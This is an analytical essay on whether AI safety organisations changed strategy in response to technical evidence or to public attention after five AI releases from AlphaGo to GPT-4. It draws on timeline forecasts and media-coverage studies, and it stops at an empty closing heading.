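# Public attention and technical evidence as causes of change in AI safety strategy

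## The question, the five releases and the terms

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing severe harm, up to and including human extinction. Since the mid-2010s AI laboratories have produced a series of landmark systems, and AI safety organisations have responded to them in a puzzling way. In May 2020 researchers at the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language program that could take on many new tasks after seeing only a few examples of each. In November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot, to anyone with a web browser. Specialists learned more from GPT-3, because ChatGPT was a refined version of a model that had finished training early in 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Yet AI safety organisations changed their strategy more after ChatGPT.

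An AI release could change safety strategy because of what specialists learn from it about the technology, or because of how many other people notice it. The two often happen together, so they are hard to tell apart, but the difference matters for planning. If technical evidence causes the changes, an organisation that follows the research closely can anticipate its own next change in strategy. If publicity causes them, the timing depends on consumers and editors, and a dangerous advance that nobody outside the field notices may bring no response.

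### What strategy covers

Most AI safety organisations are non-profit research institutes, advocacy groups or charitable funders, but some AI companies and governments also have safety teams. Their strategy is how they divide money, staff and political effort among a few activities. Technical researchers look for ways to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, a problem they call alignment. Policy work means drafting rules and advising officials, and public advocacy means addressing voters and the press. Training programmes bring new people into the field, and funders decide which of these activities can grow.

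In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe the range of AI safety work from a funder's perspective. Their foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), began to support AI safety in 2015. It first concentrated on academic research, new institutions and training, because its staff could not tell which policies would help. As late as 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, one of its programme directors, was publicly asking whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it by favouring development in countries with weaker standards. Berger and Oehlsen now list a much wider range of work as valuable: tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasting, journalism, public awareness, technical safeguards, safety standards, national and international policy, and fellowships.

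A strategy shift is a lasting change in how an organisation, funder or government allocates its money, staff or political effort. An open letter or a blog post expressing alarm does not count unless changes in budgets or jobs follow.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has changed strategy several times. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They gave up that belief and turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mainly built communities concerned with threats to humanity's survival. It turned to theoretical alignment research in 2013, to a set of engineering-heavy research projects in 2017, and to policy and communications in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives "broad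 public communication and policy change" as the new top priority, though some technical research was to continue. Three of these turns came before any of the five releases below, so a shift that follows a release may not have been a response to it.

### The five releases

| Date | Release | What the system was |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol | A program for the board game Go, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind |
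| February 2019 | GPT-2 | A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI at first withheld in its full size |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | A language model with 175 billion parameters that takes on new tasks from a few written examples |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | A free chatbot built on a model of the GPT-3.5 series |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A more capable successor to GPT-3.5 that accepts images as well as text |

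AlphaGo's release was a contest that the public could watch but not join. Computers had long beaten people at chess by calculating through the possible moves, but Go has far too many for that. When the last game ended on 15 March, the business magazine Fortune (2016) reported that Go masters believed the game depends on human creativity and intuition. AlphaGo combined deep learning, in which layered networks pick up patterns from data, with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. It won four games of five, which Google said surprised its own makers.

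The other four entries are language models or products built on one. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February 2019, along with the decision to withhold the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. A few months later the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing smaller versions before larger ones so that it could watch for misuse.

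GPT-3 changed how people could use a language model. Until then, getting good results on a new task usually meant training the model further on thousands of examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead left the model's parameters unchanged and put a description of the task, typically with ten to a hundred examples, into the text it was to continue. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier model of its type.

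ChatGPT added a conversational form and instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a language model follow requests instead of just continuing text. It launched on 30 November 2022, so quietly that many OpenAI employees missed it, according to an account that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023). Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it immediately, though only with text, and software developers had to join a waiting list. Of the five systems, only ChatGPT was available for free from the first day to people without technical skill.

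### The terms

Capability evidence is information about what AI systems can do, or soon will, that should change an informed person's forecast. An impressive result is therefore not strong evidence if an informed person already expected it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. This was new information for most observers. But OpenAI had already forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance, including its average error in predicting text, by extrapolating from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Staff who trusted those forecasts already expected part of what GPT-4 could do. Any estimate of the evidence in a release has to start from what specialists expected just before it.

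Public salience, or public attention, is how much notice a subject gets from the public, the press and politicians. It can be lower or higher than evidence of capability would suggest. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it conceded that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation, so a user who only chatted with both might have missed the jump in exam results. ChatGPT, by contrast, drew far more attention than the people who knew the technology best had expected. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on how staff felt about it before the launch: "None of us were that enamored by it." The highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and the chatbot had a million within five days.

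The salience of AI risk is narrower. It means attention to severe harm from AI, as distinct from attention to AI products, jobs or national competition. A release can draw a great deal of attention to AI but little to this kind of harm. Google noted that after AlphaGo's match, Americans searched for the rules of Go and sales of Go boards rose in Korea, neither of which is a sign of worry about AI. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* ran under a headline about "the world's hottest technology" and Microsoft's billions. Readers of such a story learn that AI is important, but they may not come away thinking it dangerous. A measure of press coverage that combines the two kinds of attention will therefore overstate how much a release helped people warning of catastrophe.

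Timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed humans at most important work. Forecasters do not always have the same event in mind, so their dates may not be directly comparable. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its staff remember that estimate as very bold. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one researcher who answered 52. Technical news can affect strategy mainly by changing timelines. An institute that expects AGI in thirty years has time to train students and wait for theory to mature, while one that expects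 it in nine has reason to doubt that slow research will pay off in time. MIRI said it doubted that technical alignment work would pay off in time unless policy could give the field more years.

The Overton window is the range of policies that someone can propose in public without being dismissed as absurd. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but until recently it put more hope in a technical solution because such an agreement looked so remote. In its view, the release of ChatGPT and other events of 2023 "seem to have shifted the Overton window in a lot of groups". Machine-learning researchers, legislators and newspaper readers can each have their own window. The window does not always move with salience. A subject may fill the newspapers for months without changing which remedies politicians will discuss.

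### Three hypotheses

Strategy may change in response to technical evidence. When a system does something specialists did not expect to see for years, they shorten their timelines or raise their estimate of the danger, and the organisations they run or advise change their plans. If so, the size of a shift should depend on how surprised specialists were, regardless of press coverage. GPT-3 should have produced a large shift and ChatGPT a small one. The shift after GPT-4 should have been between those two or larger than both, depending on how far the model exceeded informed expectations.

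Someone who holds this view can answer the puzzle in two ways. Organisations need time to hire people and rewrite budgets, so some of the changes in 2023 could be a late response to GPT-3, released in 2020. GPT-4 also came out only fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so its abilities may have caused changes that seem to come from ChatGPT's fame. Both answers can be checked. A late response to GPT-3 should show up in plans, hiring and grants from 2020 to 2022, and GPT-4 cannot explain decisions that organisations made before they knew what it could do.

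The rival hypothesis is that strategy follows public attention. Writing a policy paper or calling a legislator's office takes about as much effort in a quiet year as in a loud one, but in a loud year more reporters return calls and more donors have already heard of the problem. Shifts in strategy should then track publicity, whatever the technical news. ChatGPT should have changed strategy more than GPT-3 did, and organisations should do less public work once press coverage falls. AlphaGo had a huge audience, so if attention of any kind were enough, a shift should have followed in 2016. If only attention to AI risk counts, AlphaGo may not be a counterexample, but someone has to measure that attention separately and before looking at the response, because otherwise any failed prediction could be blamed on the wrong sort of attention.

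Another possibility is that evidence and attention have different effects. Evidence would shape what people in the field believe and what they quietly prepare, such as research agendas, small grants, draft proposals and a network of people who know the subject. Attention would determine when and where public action is worthwhile. If so, GPT-3 should have changed forecasts and research plans without producing campaigns. The campaigns should have come after ChatGPT, run largely by people who had been worried for years and were promoting ideas that predated the publicity. A burst of attention should achieve little where nobody had prepared for it.

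MIRI cited both technical evidence and public attention as reasons for its turn to policy and communications. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which deepened their pessimism. The public and policymakers also took arguments about extinction more seriously than staff had expected, which made outreach look worth the effort. This fits the idea that the two causes play different roles, but the fit may be misleading. An organisation explaining a decision it has already made tends to list every consideration in its favour, and MIRI's list does not show which reasons would have been enough alone.

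The two-jobs hypothesis gives a role to both causes, so it can fit almost any history unless its defenders commit to an order of events and to the kind of change each cause produces. It would be hard to defend if organisations had started expensive public campaigns over technical news that the press ignored, or if publicity containing no technical news had changed the forecasts of people who already followed the research.

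## How much technical news each release carried

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how much news about timelines a release carried. Take someone who is unsure whether timelines are short or long. They ask how probable a new result was if timelines are short, and how probable it was if timelines are long. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which the result should multiply their odds on short timelines:

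odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if timelines are short ÷ probability of the result if timelines are long)

A factor of 1 means that the result carried no news about timelines.

How much news a release carries depends greatly on the observer. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider gives short timelines a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks that a fluent chatbot would have appeared by now with probability 0.6 if timelines are short and 0.1 if they are long. When one appears, she multiplies her odds by 6, to 6 to 9, and her probability of short timelines rises to 40 per cent. An insider also starts at 10 per cent, but he has used the chatbot's underlying model for months and was nearly certain that someone could turn it into a chatbot. He gives the event a probability of 0.97 if timelines are short and 0.95 if they are long, so he multiplies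 his odds by only about 1.02 and ends at 10.2 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly. The insider may have made a jump as large as hers when he first used the model.

A release can surprise people without teaching them anything about timelines. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review, and they still could not explain its popularity. They knew the model's abilities well, but the public's tastes surprised them. The news in successive releases also overlaps. Someone who revised their forecast after ChatGPT should have expected more from GPT-4, and so should have revised it less when GPT-4 came out. Forecasters rarely write down both probabilities before a release, so for real systems the method supports a rough ranking better than exact factors.

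### Go, scale and learning from examples

Specialists in computer Go had expected it to be a long time before a program beat a professional on a full-sized board. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, published in *Nature* in January 2016, described this as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. AlphaGo had achieved it in October 2015, beating the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Readers of the paper therefore had much of the news before the match with Lee Sedol in March. The match showed them that the program could also beat one of the best players alive.

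A ten-year error is strong evidence about Go but weaker evidence about AGI. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and no hidden information, and a program can practise by playing itself as often as computing power allows. Someone with long timelines could accept that computers would master such a game early without expecting the same in medicine or law. The case for a larger revision rested on AlphaGo's method. It had learned to judge positions from data and practice, whereas earlier game programs had relied more on handwritten rules. The right factor depends on how well that method works outside games, which a Go match could not settle.

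GPT-2 was more direct evidence about generality. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, yet it achieved record results on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction without training on the tests' data. It could also answer some questions, summarise and translate, though far less well than systems built for those tasks. One simple training objective had produced many rudimentary skills, but they were weak enough that a sceptic could still regard them as a curiosity.

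GPT-3 was a test of whether a much larger model would be good at the same skills. It kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 but had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and found that the larger ones were better at learning a task from examples. After seeing a few worked sums, the full model added two-digit numbers almost without error, while the version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of such sums right.

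Part of this was foreseeable, as was part of GPT-4's performance later. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had reported that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model gets larger and is trained with more data and computing power. It was much harder to predict which skills a lower error would bring.

Specialists also disagreed about what learning from a few examples meant. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, had thought that AI might need to learn new skills efficiently before it could change the world, and that training it to do so might be very expensive. She did not think GPT-3's kind of learning was much evidence on this point. Cotra (2022) explains in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that a language model that sees a few English sentences with their French translations and then translates another has not learned a new skill,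 because it already knew both languages. A bilingual person would understand the task at once. She would have been more impressed by a model that had trained on a number of video games and could then learn to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours. An informed observer could therefore take GPT-3 as good evidence that scale works while doubting that it showed machines had begun to learn as people do.

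### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 added

GPT-3.5 is an updated form of GPT-3. Without instruction tuning, such a model may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI tuned it for ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A large group of people first read prompts and responses and said which responses they preferred. Further training then made the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. The raters favoured answers that were helpful, truthful and inoffensive. For a chatbot, OpenAI also wanted the model to ask what an unclear question meant and to refuse some requests.

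OpenAI had already done nearly all of this in January 2022, when it released InstructGPT. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that both came from the same language model and a similar procedure. For ChatGPT the team added conversational data and adjusted the training a little. Much of the technical news had therefore come with InstructGPT. OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of an instruction-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When ChatGPT appeared, readers of OpenAI's publications had known for ten months that human feedback could improve a model's usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size.

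Two senior figures at OpenAI said that ChatGPT was not much more capable than the company's earlier models. John Schulman, a co-founder, told Heaven that its raw capabilities on standard benchmarks were about the same, and that the difference was that people could use it more easily. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said: "It's not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously." He added that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. Both men were looking back and explaining why they had launched a famous product so quietly, and Leike also called the gain in helpfulness "amazing progress". Still, outside users formed a similar view. One who tested the version that OpenAI gave to developers about a week before ChatGPT found it only a bit better than its predecessor at trivia questions.

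ChatGPT may also have given insiders new evidence about the market for language models. In August 2022 Cotra was surprised that companies had not done more to commercialise these models. She had expected products such as assistants that write emails. She also argued that if AI had lucrative uses in the near term, investment in chips and research would probably grow faster than its historical trend, and powerful AI would arrive sooner. ChatGPT's rapid spread was evidence that such uses existed, so it could shorten an insider's timeline even if the chatbot's abilities could not.

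Specialists learned about GPT-4 at different times. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch and seven months before GPT-4's own. OpenAI staff and the outside testers they invited knew what it could do while the public was still getting used to the weaker ChatGPT. Microsoft then gave others an early look through Bing Chat, a search chatbot that, as Heaven notes, many people assumed to be a version of the unannounced model. By the time OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results, some of the best-informed observers had known about its abilities for half a year.

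The exam results were weaker evidence than they first appeared. In 2024 Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that GPT-4's place in the top tenth on the bar exam depended on comparing it with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 ranked at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed. GPT-4 still improves on GPT-3.5 after this correction, because a fairer comparison group lowers both models' rankings. But the correction weakens the inference from "top tenth" to "as good as a strong young lawyer", which was already doubtful because exams reward recall of material that a language model has read in bulk.

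For people who followed the research, GPT-3 and GPT-4 probably carried the most news about timelines, and ChatGPT carried less. GPT-4 surprised even some of MIRI's staff. The order is different for people who had paid no attention to language models since GPT-2, because ChatGPT showed them nearly four years of progress at once.

### How forecasts moved

Cotra's published estimates record in detail how one informed person's beliefs changed. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay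 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, her report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

In August 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She calculated that her odds had risen by a factor of about 3, from 0.15:0.85 to 0.35:0.65. On this scale, two years of observation and thought changed her view half as much as a single chatbot changed the outsider's view in the invented example.

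No single release explains that change. She had done most of the work on the report by July 2020, which by her account was a month after GPT-3's release, so her starting point may already have included some of what GPT-3 showed. The update came three months before ChatGPT. She called the changes "fairly gradual" and ranked an argument first among her reasons. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to speed up everything else, which is a lower bar than automating science as a whole. She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. She ranked observed progress lower. Deep learning had not "hit a wall", and it had beaten forecasters' predictions on some benchmarks, though she was unsure how much weight to give that.

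She also acknowledged social pressures on her numbers. A large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, which gave her a reason to move slowly, but most of her friends already believed in short timelines and rarely told her that hers were too short. She expected the main practical effect to be that she would express urgency more forcefully when recruiting people to AI safety. It seems that shorter timelines could change how a specialist talked to possible recruits even without press coverage.

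Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has a series with many more points. One question asks when developers will announce "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a mixed set of tests. The tests include solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and exploring the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, apparently written early in 2023, gives the community's date as January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT's launch. On 19 April 2022 the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* recorded a date of 2033, and an update soon changed it to 2029. At the end of October, a month before the launch, the date was 2028.

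Forecasters brought the date forward by about fourteen years before ChatGPT launched, and by about two years in the months around the launch. The steepest drop coincided with a run of strong research results in spring 2022, including PaLM, a large language model from Google. This looks like a response to evidence, but attention may also have contributed. About 60 new forecasters joined the question within a few days that April, increasing the total by roughly a fifth, and some observers suspected that alarmed discussion on blogs and forums had attracted them. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out, an aggregate forecast can change because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

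The wording of the question also matters. One forecaster had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system. When DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that did both, he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. Gato removed an obstacle specific to that question, so his view of AI in general may have shifted by much less than eight years. GPT-3's effect is harder to trace. On what appears to be the same question, the forecast was 2032 in November 2020, six months after GPT-3's release, but had moved later, to 2036, by the spring of 2022. If GPT-3 had brought the date forward, part of that effect did not last.

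The third record covers machine-learning researchers in general, most of whom do not work on AI safety. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them four times. Its main question is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, defines this as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second question is when machines could fully automate every occupation. The dates below show when the combined forecasts reach a 50 per cent probability.

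| When researchers answered | Number of respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The December 2024 figures come from an article in the Hungarian financial press, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which summarises the survey round that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The two sources differ by a year on the 2022 result.

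Between 2016 and 2022 the main date hardly moved, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 both appeared in those years, and the date for full automation moved later. Forecasts in a separate survey did not move earlier after GPT-2 either. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and a second aggregate in the same study moved from 2062 to 2076. The main date then moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, a period AI Impacts describes as an "eventful fourteen months".

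That jump is the best sign in any of the three records that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed expert forecasts, but their effects cannot be separated using the survey because both came out between the two rounds, along with everything else that laboratories published in those months. AI Impacts kept most of the questions identical but widened its sample from authors at two leading venues to authors at six, so some of the change may be due to the different mix of respondents.

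The timing fits poorly with a simple version of the evidence hypothesis. By the summer of 2022, researchers had had two years to consider GPT-3, and as a group they had not shortened their forecasts. GPT-4 may have been much stronger evidence. But many machine-learning researchers work on other problems and may never have used GPT-3, which would make them more like the outsider in the example than the insider. A famous, free chatbot could have been their first real encounter with evidence that language-model specialists had had for years. In that case, publicity changed expert opinion by bringing old technical news to people qualified to understand it.

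The newest round further complicates the link with landmark releases. None of the five systems appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, yet the main date moved another five years closer. According to Portfolio, the median researcher's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, also rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Only about a tenth of those invited took part. The survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they once did at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The answers were already more than 18 months old at publication, so they don't cover reactions to the systems of 2025 and 2026.

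All these dates are less certain than they appear. In the December 2024 round, the two questions gave answers 56 years apart, a gap several times larger than any change in the main date between rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the headline figures depend heavily on how individual answers are combined. A change between two rounds that use the same questions and methods is more informative than either date alone.

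Isolating the effect of one release would require forecasts from the same people shortly before and after it. Cotra's two estimates are two years apart, the surveys were at least fourteen months apart, and the crowd on Metaculus kept changing. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, one commenter on AI risk said it had barely changed the date they gave, because they had seen other language models, but had made short timelines feel much more real. None of the three sources would capture that effect.

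## How much public attention each release drew

ChatGPT drew more public attention than any of the other four releases, although specialists learned little about timelines from it. The size of the difference is hard to estimate because the figures for each release measure different things.

### What the measures count

Audience and user figures come closest to counting people, but companies usually supply them and have a reason to prefer large numbers. A cumulative figure can include the same person several times, and someone who watched for a minute counts as much as someone who stayed for hours. Search volume reflects what people chose to look up. Google Trends, the usual source, reports it only relative to the peak in the chosen period, so the data doesn't show how many people searched.

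News counts also let researchers examine what journalists wrote, but the counts depend on which outlets they include and how they find the articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. It excludes paywalled sites, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. The researchers found the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate growth. Their summary gives a tenfold rise in media attention, but their monthly averages rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after, a little more than sixfold.

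Polls measure opinion, which may not change when attention does, and their results depend on how the questions are worded. Counts of legislative speeches and hearings measure politicians' attention, but a passing mention of AI in a trade debate counts as much as a warning about its dangers.

### AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3

Google estimated that 280 million people watched AlphaGo's five games live, according to Power, the Japan correspondent of an American Go newsletter. The estimate adds up the audiences of all five games, so someone who watched every game is counted five times. If every viewer did so, the total would represent 56 million people.

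Most of these viewers were probably in East Asia. Google said that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams, and that a hashtag for the match had 200 million page views on the Chinese social network Sina Weibo. Top Go players are celebrities in South Korea, according to The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*, and the television channel KBS suspended its normal programmes to show the last game. DeepMind's YouTube stream with English commentary had at most 99,896 viewers at one time, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). The total for all five games was about 2,800 times that peak, though a total is always higher than a peak. But the match made the front page of The New York Times, so many Americans who never watched a game will have heard of it.

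The reaction also differed between countries. The 2017 South China Morning Post article *Now it's personal* cites Korean headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who said many people drank alcohol after one of the defeats. Korean professors told the newspaper that the match had taught the public about AI and made AI investment a popular government catchphrase. Much of the alarm they described was about South Korea being behind the United States and China, and the government responded with new spending on AI. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening.

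Audience figures can also understate public interest. In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in China. Chinese authorities banned live coverage, television stations ignored the match, and newspaper reports were brief and did not mention Google. Fans still followed the games on streaming sites that copied each move onto their own boards, so a low official audience would reflect censorship more than a lack of interest.

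There are no user figures to show how much public attention GPT-2 drew. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model gave journalists a simpler story than its test scores, and in February 2019 The Guardian ran a headline calling it a fake text generator that "may be too dangerous to release". OpenAI feared misuse of the text, so even this alarming coverage was mostly about misinformation rather than AI escaping human control. Few readers could try the model themselves, so they had little to keep them interested once the articles stopped.

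News coverage of AI seems to have been declining at the time. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Hekman, who examined four British and American outlets over 11 years and found that coverage had fallen since 2018. The sample is narrow, but the decline is hard to reconcile with great public interest in GPT-2.

GPT-3 had a small and unusual group of users. From June 2020 software developers could apply to use it through a programming interface, and OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021. In March 2021 OpenAI said tens of thousands of developers were building on the model. Other people mostly saw what someone else had done with it. The best-known example was an essay published in The Guardian in September 2020, which the newspaper's editors had assembled from several of GPT-3's outputs.

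### ChatGPT and GPT-4

According to Fortune, ChatGPT reached one million users in five days, while Facebook took ten months. The more famous figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, is an estimate that analysts at the bank UBS made from web-traffic data.

Audience size alone is a doubtful basis for ranking the releases, partly because it leaves out how long the attention lasted and how much effort it took. AlphaGo had 280 million viewers to ChatGPT's 100 million users, but the Go match was over within ten days and viewers only had to watch. ChatGPT's users had to open an account and think of something to type, and their number was still growing after two months.

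The news counts give a better idea of how far interest spread. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected dated from before the launch. Coverage grew roughly tenfold at each of the five Indian sites. Forbes had written more about AI than any other site in the sample, and its AI coverage still rose more than sixfold. Between half and three-quarters of the later articles at nearly all the outlets mentioned ChatGPT. Many others discussed AI without mentioning it, so the chatbot apparently made editors more interested in the whole subject.

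None of these figures measures attention to GPT-4 separately. It came out in the middle of the six months after ChatGPT's launch, when coverage was already high, and attention to it had begun before its release. In January 2023, Fortune reported that OpenAI was testing a more powerful model called GPT-4 and might release it "imminently". GPT-4 had a large audience from its first day partly because ChatGPT had already attracted one.

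### Why ChatGPT spread

OpenAI had offered much the same technology for most of a year without attracting much public attention, so something other than the model's abilities must explain the difference. Easier access was part of the reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT in a tweet with a link, and anyone who followed the link could open a free account, whereas GPT-3's users paid according to how much text they processed. OpenAI covered ChatGPT's computing cost, which Altman put at "single-digit cents" for each interaction and which probably came to many millions of dollars a month.

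OpenAI made GPT-3 easier to access by removing its waiting list in November 2021, but people outside the software industry barely noticed. The page was built for developers, and the model might continue a question instead of answering it. ChatGPT had a chat window, which most people already knew how to use from messaging, and instruction tuning meant it usually answered ordinary requests.

The chat window does not fully explain ChatGPT's success either. OpenAI gave the chatbot to test users before the launch, and they were unenthusiastic. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Fortune that the testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI put the project aside and tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data for those and returned to the general one.

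Sharing may have solved the testers' problem. Within 24 hours of the launch, a programmer had used ChatGPT to find faults in his code, a food blogger had asked for a biscuit recipe, an engineer had requested a script for the sitcom Seinfeld, and a dermatologist had tried it on medical questions. Students gave it their homework. People could easily post the resulting text online, and each post gave readers an idea of what to try. A small group of testers working separately could not produce as many examples. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but nobody tested it, for example by releasing the same chatbot without an easy way to copy its answers.

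People could also judge ChatGPT by using it, whereas those who read about GPT-2 had to trust a journalist's description. A teacher could give ChatGPT an essay question and see at once that the answer might pass in her own class. School districts in New York City, Baltimore and Los Angeles blocked the chatbot on their networks within two months. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with it after users submitted too many that were plausible but wrong. News of each decision reached people who did not follow technology.

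A commercial race then kept the subject in the news. Google, whose search business looked vulnerable, reportedly declared a "code red" and planned to release 20 AI products within the year. Microsoft agreed to invest as much as $10 billion more in OpenAI. Google already had a powerful chatbot, LaMDA, but had hesitated to release it for fear of damaging its reputation. LaMDA is a useful comparison for ChatGPT because it was broadly the same kind of system and came from a far larger company, but the public could not try it and investors did not compete over it.

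Altman was as surprised as his staff, and said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". If the people who knew the most about the product underestimated the response by a factor of ten, advocates and funders could hardly have planned for the publicity.

### Attention to AI and attention to its dangers

To separate news about harm from other news about AI, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels sentences by the kind of situation they describe, such as someone giving a warning or being at risk. They applied it to 49,120 sentences about AI and listed labels connected with danger, crime, weapons and deception.

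The share of articles with at least one such label rose modestly, from 37.7 per cent before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8 per cent after it. Multiplying these shares by the average number of articles a month gives about 50 articles a month with danger language before the launch and about 377 after, or about seven and a half times as many. Had the share stayed the same, the number would still have grown more than sixfold. Readers therefore saw many more mentions of danger in early 2023 mainly because there was much more news about AI.

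The labels are crude, because a sentence about AI that detects fraud also contains the language of danger, so two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 and 31 per cent of the sentences from the first period, and in 64 and 67.5 per cent of those from the second. This shift is larger than the article count suggests, and it is the study's best evidence that the tone of coverage had changed.

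Much of the new danger was fraud, cheating and abuse, which became easier once anyone could produce fluent text. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences by one count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other. This category is the closest to what AI safety organisations mean by AI risk, though "the dangers of AI" in a newspaper can mean anything from unemployment to extinction. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, so it covers GPT-4 and that spring's open letters as well as ChatGPT, and the researchers do not claim that ChatGPT alone caused the change.

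A few pollsters asked about extinction directly. In April 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Some 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, and 40 per cent were not very or not at all concerned. That level of concern is high for a subject that had been obscure six months earlier. But many respondents may not have considered extinction before the question raised it, or thought about it again afterwards.

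### What Americans tell pollsters

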